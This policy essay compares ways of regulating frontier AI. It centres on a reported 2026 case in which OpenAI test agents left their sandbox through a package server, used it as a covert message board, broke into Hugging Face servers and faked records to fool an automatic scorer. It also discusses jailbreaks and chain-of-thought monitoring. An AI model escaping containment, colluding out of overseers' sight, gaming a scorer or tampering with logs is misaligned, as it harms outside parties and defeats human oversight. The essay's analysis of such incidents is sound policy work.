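Z.ai used a version of this for its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the risk of misuse and first let approved security partners evaluate the model. It then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the company itself and doesn't show what result would have persuaded it to keep the weights private.

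Before a developer releases a model's weights, testers should also try to misuse the model as an attacker would. For M, they could fine-tune a copy to write attack code and compare it with the best open-weight model available. If the altered M succeeded in 60 of 100 tests and the existing model in 55, releasing M would add little risk. If the existing model succeeded in only 5, M's developer should keep the weights private. Testing only the unaltered M would understate the risk, because it refuses every request that doesn't include the jailbreak.

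Few developers have reported such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Even careful testers will miss some attack methods, and new ones may appear later. A developer should therefore leave a margin between the worst result in its tests and the level of danger it would accept. This margin should be wider than for a hosted model, because the developer can't correct a mistake once the model is released.

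## Site-bound safety plans and post-market duties compared

Testing before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model, but the tests can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and no customer had a copy to recall.

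No single kind of rule deals with every hazard from frontier AI. A site-bound safety plan best suits hazards that arise on the developer's own computers. Post-market duties work better for faults that appear once people are using a hosted model. Approval before release makes most sense for models whose weights a developer wants to publish, because nobody can recall the weights once they are out.

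### The attack on Hugging Face

In the ExploitGym test, a model receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must write an attack that retrieves a hidden string of characters. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI's research network.

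On 8 July agents began using this server to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, using login credentials they found online and flaws they discovered in its systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

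METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the report.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call responders advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused the package server to fail, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They closed the route the agents had used, and tests resumed on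 7 July, four days before the attack began.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them.

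OpenAI didn't detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI linked it to its own agents while investigating an alert about its own network.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes agents reasoning about how the test would score them. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping the answers off the internet would do little to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

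Both accounts agree that many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A chemical plant's safety report has to identify the conditions that could lead to a major accident, and a similar report here could usefully have started with the list of tasks that no model had solved.

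METR's investigation has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. METR also didn't check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings, so the dates of those warnings come only from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to invent warnings that it had missed.

OpenAI's response resembled a recall in which it was the only customer. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and locking up the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down a version it had overlooked. A company that needs several extra days to find every copy on its own computers should keep a register of them, as a car maker keeps a list of vehicle identification numbers.

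The second model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product. Its agents also ran commands on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data. But recalling it from customers wouldn't have stopped the test, and the customers' version had safeguards that the test version lacked. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

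### Which approach fits which hazard

The table compares the three approaches on five hazards. "Approval" means that a company needs a regulator's permission before it releases a model.

| Hazard | Site-bound plan | Post-market duties | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft of weights** | Best fit. The weights are on computers the developer controls, and an inspector can check who has access. | Weak. An authority can warn likely targets, but a recall can't reach the thief. | Weak, since a thief can strike before the application. It helps if the regulator checks security before training. |
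| **Agent escaping during internal testing** | Best fit. The plan can set rules on isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. | A recall has no product to act on. Duties to report the incident and warn victims still help. | Too late if it begins at release. Permission before training would cover the tests. |
| **Jailbreak found after release** | Partial. The developer can promise to fix jailbreaks, but it also decides which ones count. | Best fit for a hosted model. Outsiders can report the jailbreak, and the developer can repair every copy it hosts. | Partial. Testing finds some jailbreaks, and attackers find others later. |
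| **Slow harm across many users** | Poor. An inspector at the developer's offices would see nothing wrong. | Best fit, if someone collects comparable data for long enough. | Poor. A few months of tests can't show a harm that takes years. |
| **Misuse of open weights** | Covers the model only until the developer publishes it. | Weak. Warnings and takedowns reach some of the copies. | Best fit. An authority can still refuse, and the testers can try what an attacker would try. |

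If a regulator required hacking tests like ExploitGym before every release, companies would run more of them, and escapes could become more common unless the regulator also checked how the tests were run. Drug trials pose a similar problem because they can injure volunteers, so a company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people. An AI regulator could likewise ask to see the isolation and monitoring plan before a company tests a powerful model with its safeguards off.

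A safety plan can easily leave out harm that accumulates slowly. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong drug doses that seriously injure two people a week, each in a different city, for a total of 104 people in a year. The frameworks that California's SB 53 requires concern risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident". Each injury is a separate incident, so the frameworks don't have to mention them, whereas drug regulators would look for this pattern.

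### Extending the developers' own frameworks

People who want to build on frontier safety frameworks can point to how quickly OpenAI changed its rules after the attack, since a legislature could hardly have written such specific rules so soon. Within about five weeks, OpenAI required automatic monitoring of the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. The requirement covers training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

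A framework can also follow a model from training to daily use, whereas American vehicle law starts when a car leaves the maker's control. Companies already keep these frameworks, and they know their own systems better than any official does. Adding monitoring after release would mean extending a document that large developers in California must already obey.

The main weakness of this approach is that the company decides what its own rules cover, as the same incident shows. OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they probably won't do as well on the next one.

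No one outside the company could overrule the advice to let the test continue on 27 June. Under the European rules on chemical plants, an authority can prohibit a site from operating. A framework would need a similar outside check to do the same job.

### Duties modelled on products

The best argument for recall and surveillance duties is that they don't depend on anyone foreseeing the hazard. A maker must act on a dangerous wheel whether or not its engineers foresaw that it could break. These duties suit general-purpose models because developers can't list every use in advance.

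Product law also gives a role to people outside the company, who are often the first to notice a hazard. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Amazon reported the way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and school districts supplied much of the evidence that Waymo's cars were still passing school buses. A safety plan that a company writes for itself may not give them anyone to complain to or any right to an answer.

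Advocates of these duties have a partial answer to the July attack. Recall needs a released product, but reporting and investigation don't, and a law could apply both to models that a company uses only internally. It could also require a developer to warn the owner of any system its agents have entered. Such a law would no longer be purely a product law, because its duties would begin at the developer's site. It would still not prevent an escape, which requires someone to check the sandbox before the test begins.

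### Approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024), the proposal modelled on aircraft certification, argues for requiring approval before release. After the strep medicine deaths of 1937, Congress required evidence of safety before a new drug went on sale, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse one. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, rejected the application for thalidomide. Most of the children the drug harmed were born outside the United States, and a recall could not have helped those already born with damaged limbs. Congress then gave the FDA 180 days and required trials to show that drugs worked.

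The proposal applies to any model that a company plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power. *Certified Safe* describes four stages:

1. Before training, the company needs a Training Authorization. The regulator verifies its safety and security measures, and the company estimates how the model's abilities will develop.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a list of requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to test each one.
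3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that says how the company may release it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

This scheme is much broader than a single test just before release. The first stage works like a site-bound plan that an authority can reject, and the last adds post-market duties. The scheme would probably have covered the prototype behind the July attack, which was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. An inspector might have missed the previously unknown flaws in the package server, but could have asked why agents that were supposed to work separately shared one login to it, and why nobody was monitoring their reasoning.

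The proposal also argues that few companies can afford to train such models, so a regulator would have few to watch, and that approval forces companies to share what they know. It cites aviation, where American commercial flights had suffered only two deaths since 2010. That record reflects airline operations, pilot training and years of airworthiness directives as well as certification. It also leaves out the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified but which crashed abroad.

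Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell set out the main case against copying that agency in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They see four poor fits between drug approval and frontier AI:

- It is hard to define the product. A pill stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and customers can alter it.
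- Regulators face deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial estimates the rate of a known kind of injury, whereas nobody can put a reliable probability on some of the harms people fear from AI.
- The risks can spread. A drug mostly endangers the person who takes it, but an AI model can harm people who have never used it.
- Many companies share the work. One trains the model, another hosts it, and a third builds it into a product, so a licence for the first may not control what the others do.

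The July attack supports the point about risks that spread, because Hugging Face wasn't part of the test. It's a weaker objection to approval in general, since a regulator can weigh harm to outsiders if the law requires it. The difficulty of defining the product seems more serious. Requiring a new approval for every retraining would prevent developers from fixing jailbreaks quickly, but requiring none would let them change a model substantially after it passed. Aviation regulators require approval for some design changes and let others through with less scrutiny, but they have had decades to learn which changes matter.

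The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and disagree mostly about how soon approval could work. *Certified Safe* lists five serious obstacles to its own scheme, including the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements and of finding reliable experiments to test them. Its urgent recommendations are to improve the tests, start defining what makes a model ready for release, and find better ways to track computing power. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval permanently, and they think better testing and experience with other kinds of AI rules could remove some of their objections.

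### Whether harms show early enough to correct

Post-market regulation works when small harms come before large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an authority acts after ten reports of harm. If one harmful event in a thousand is a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe among the first ten events is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. If one in ten is a catastrophe, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This difference shows why someone worried about ordinary computer crime and someone worried about a pandemic can disagree about the same recall system.

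Ordinary break-ins are probably closer to the first case, because there are many of them, most do limited damage, and a developer that notices a pattern can repair its model. A biological weapon is closer to the second, and is the best reason for requiring approval before release.

The July attack supports both sides. It was serious but not catastrophic, and it led OpenAI to strengthen its controls, which is how learning from incidents is supposed to work. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nobody can confirm that in advance, but OpenAI had earlier, smaller warnings in May, in June and on 5 July, and they didn't prevent the attack. A post-market system needs early harms to learn from and someone with the authority to stop work when they appear.

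### Whether testing predicts use

Approval is only worth the delay if a model behaves in tests much as it does in use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls the methods for anticipating misuse immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the system around it. For example, a regulator would have learned little about how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves in a long hacking test without safeguards if it had seen the model only in ChatGPT, and would have overestimated the danger to ChatGPT's customers if it had seen only the hacking test.

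Claude Fable 5 would probably have passed an approval test. Its safeguards held up well in a public competition, but Amazon's researchers found a way around them within days of release.

Models may also interfere with the tests. Some agents in ExploitGym looked for ways to alter the record of their actions because they assumed the scorer would check how they had found the answer. METR found successful fakes, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, a regulator that relies on a company's test results would need log copies that the model can't reach.

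Pre-release testing is more useful for deciding whether to publish a model's weights than for deciding whether to host the model. Testers may miss an attack technique before the weights are published, but they don't have to guess how well a filter will hold against millions of users. For a hosted model, the filter's strength is often the most important thing to know, and the best evidence of it comes after release.

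### Whether regulators have the skill

Of the three approaches, approval demands the most expertise, because the regulator has to understand a model before the public has used it. Existing agencies aren't close to having that expertise. The FAA's review of the 737 MAX took the equivalent of about 30 people working for a year, and CAISI has roughly that many staff in total. A model might be obsolete before such a review ended. The advocates' best reply is that there would be few models to review, and that the FDA also lacked its present skill when Congress first gave it the job.

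An authority also needs skill to enforce post-market duties, because it has to judge whether a jailbreak is serious and whether a repair works. But it can start from a specific report, and checking one claim takes less skill than examining everything a model might do. Enforcing a rule that relies on company frameworks takes the least skill, because officials or auditors mainly compare what a company promised with what it did.

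Outside experts could fill some of the gap. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent experts to investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents, including whether particular training runs caused it and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

METR's work on the July attack also shows the limits of depending on a company's invitation. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth an estimated $400,000. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its conclusions. An authority with a legal right to enter, like a chemical plant inspector, wouldn't have to worry about future invitations.

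### How existing frameworks and laws combine the approaches

Most developers' frameworks set conditions for halting a release, which makes them a private version of approval. The company writes the safety plan, sets the test and decides whether to release the model.

California's SB 53 makes part of this binding through duties that are mostly site-bound. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model will get around its controls. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal risk, normally every three months.

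The law takes less from the other two approaches. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, but it doesn't need permission to release it. It must also report critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to recall a model. Brookings, a think tank, describes this as a strategy of starting with "structured" transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation. This strategy fits Carpenter and Ezell's advice to learn from other kinds of rules before trying approval regulation.

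SB 53 partly solves a problem with judging models by marginal risk. The law excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form, but only if the other source isn't a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT-5.6). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot would give it too.

The definition of a critical safety incident is less helpful. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered a theft would not have to report it under that part of the definition until someone had been hurt as a result, but a warning is most useful before then.

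The attack on Hugging Face may not count either. Nobody is known to have been killed or injured, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. The attack could still fall under the rule on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. That rule applies only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reply that the faked records were aimed at an automatic scorer and didn't fool its monitors. A state that wants such attacks reported should add a plainer trigger, such as any case in which a model enters an outside computer system without permission.

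New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* traces it from the governor's first signature in December 2025 to the final amendments in March 2026, which brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers must publish frameworks, and incident reports must state whether the incident came from a company's internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. The main difference is that a new office will run New York's law. The section headings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* include disclosure by large developers and rulemaking authority. An office with its own staff and the power to write rules could build expertise that an emergency services department probably won't.

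Illinois goes furthest in checking the site plan. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless finds its core duties substantially the same as those in the other two states. Digital Policy Alert dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

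Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

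An audit like this would catch a company that promised to monitor its tests and didn't, but it would be less useful if the company had never promised to, because the developer still writes the framework that the auditor checks. A yearly audit is also too slow to stop a test that is going wrong. In the July case, the decision that mattered came on 27 June, and only OpenAI's staff could make it.

The EU has gone further than the three states in combining site-bound and post-market duties, through its Code of Practice and the Commission's power over models. Like the states, it doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The decision to publish open weights, the only one that no later order can reverse, therefore rests mainly with the developer.
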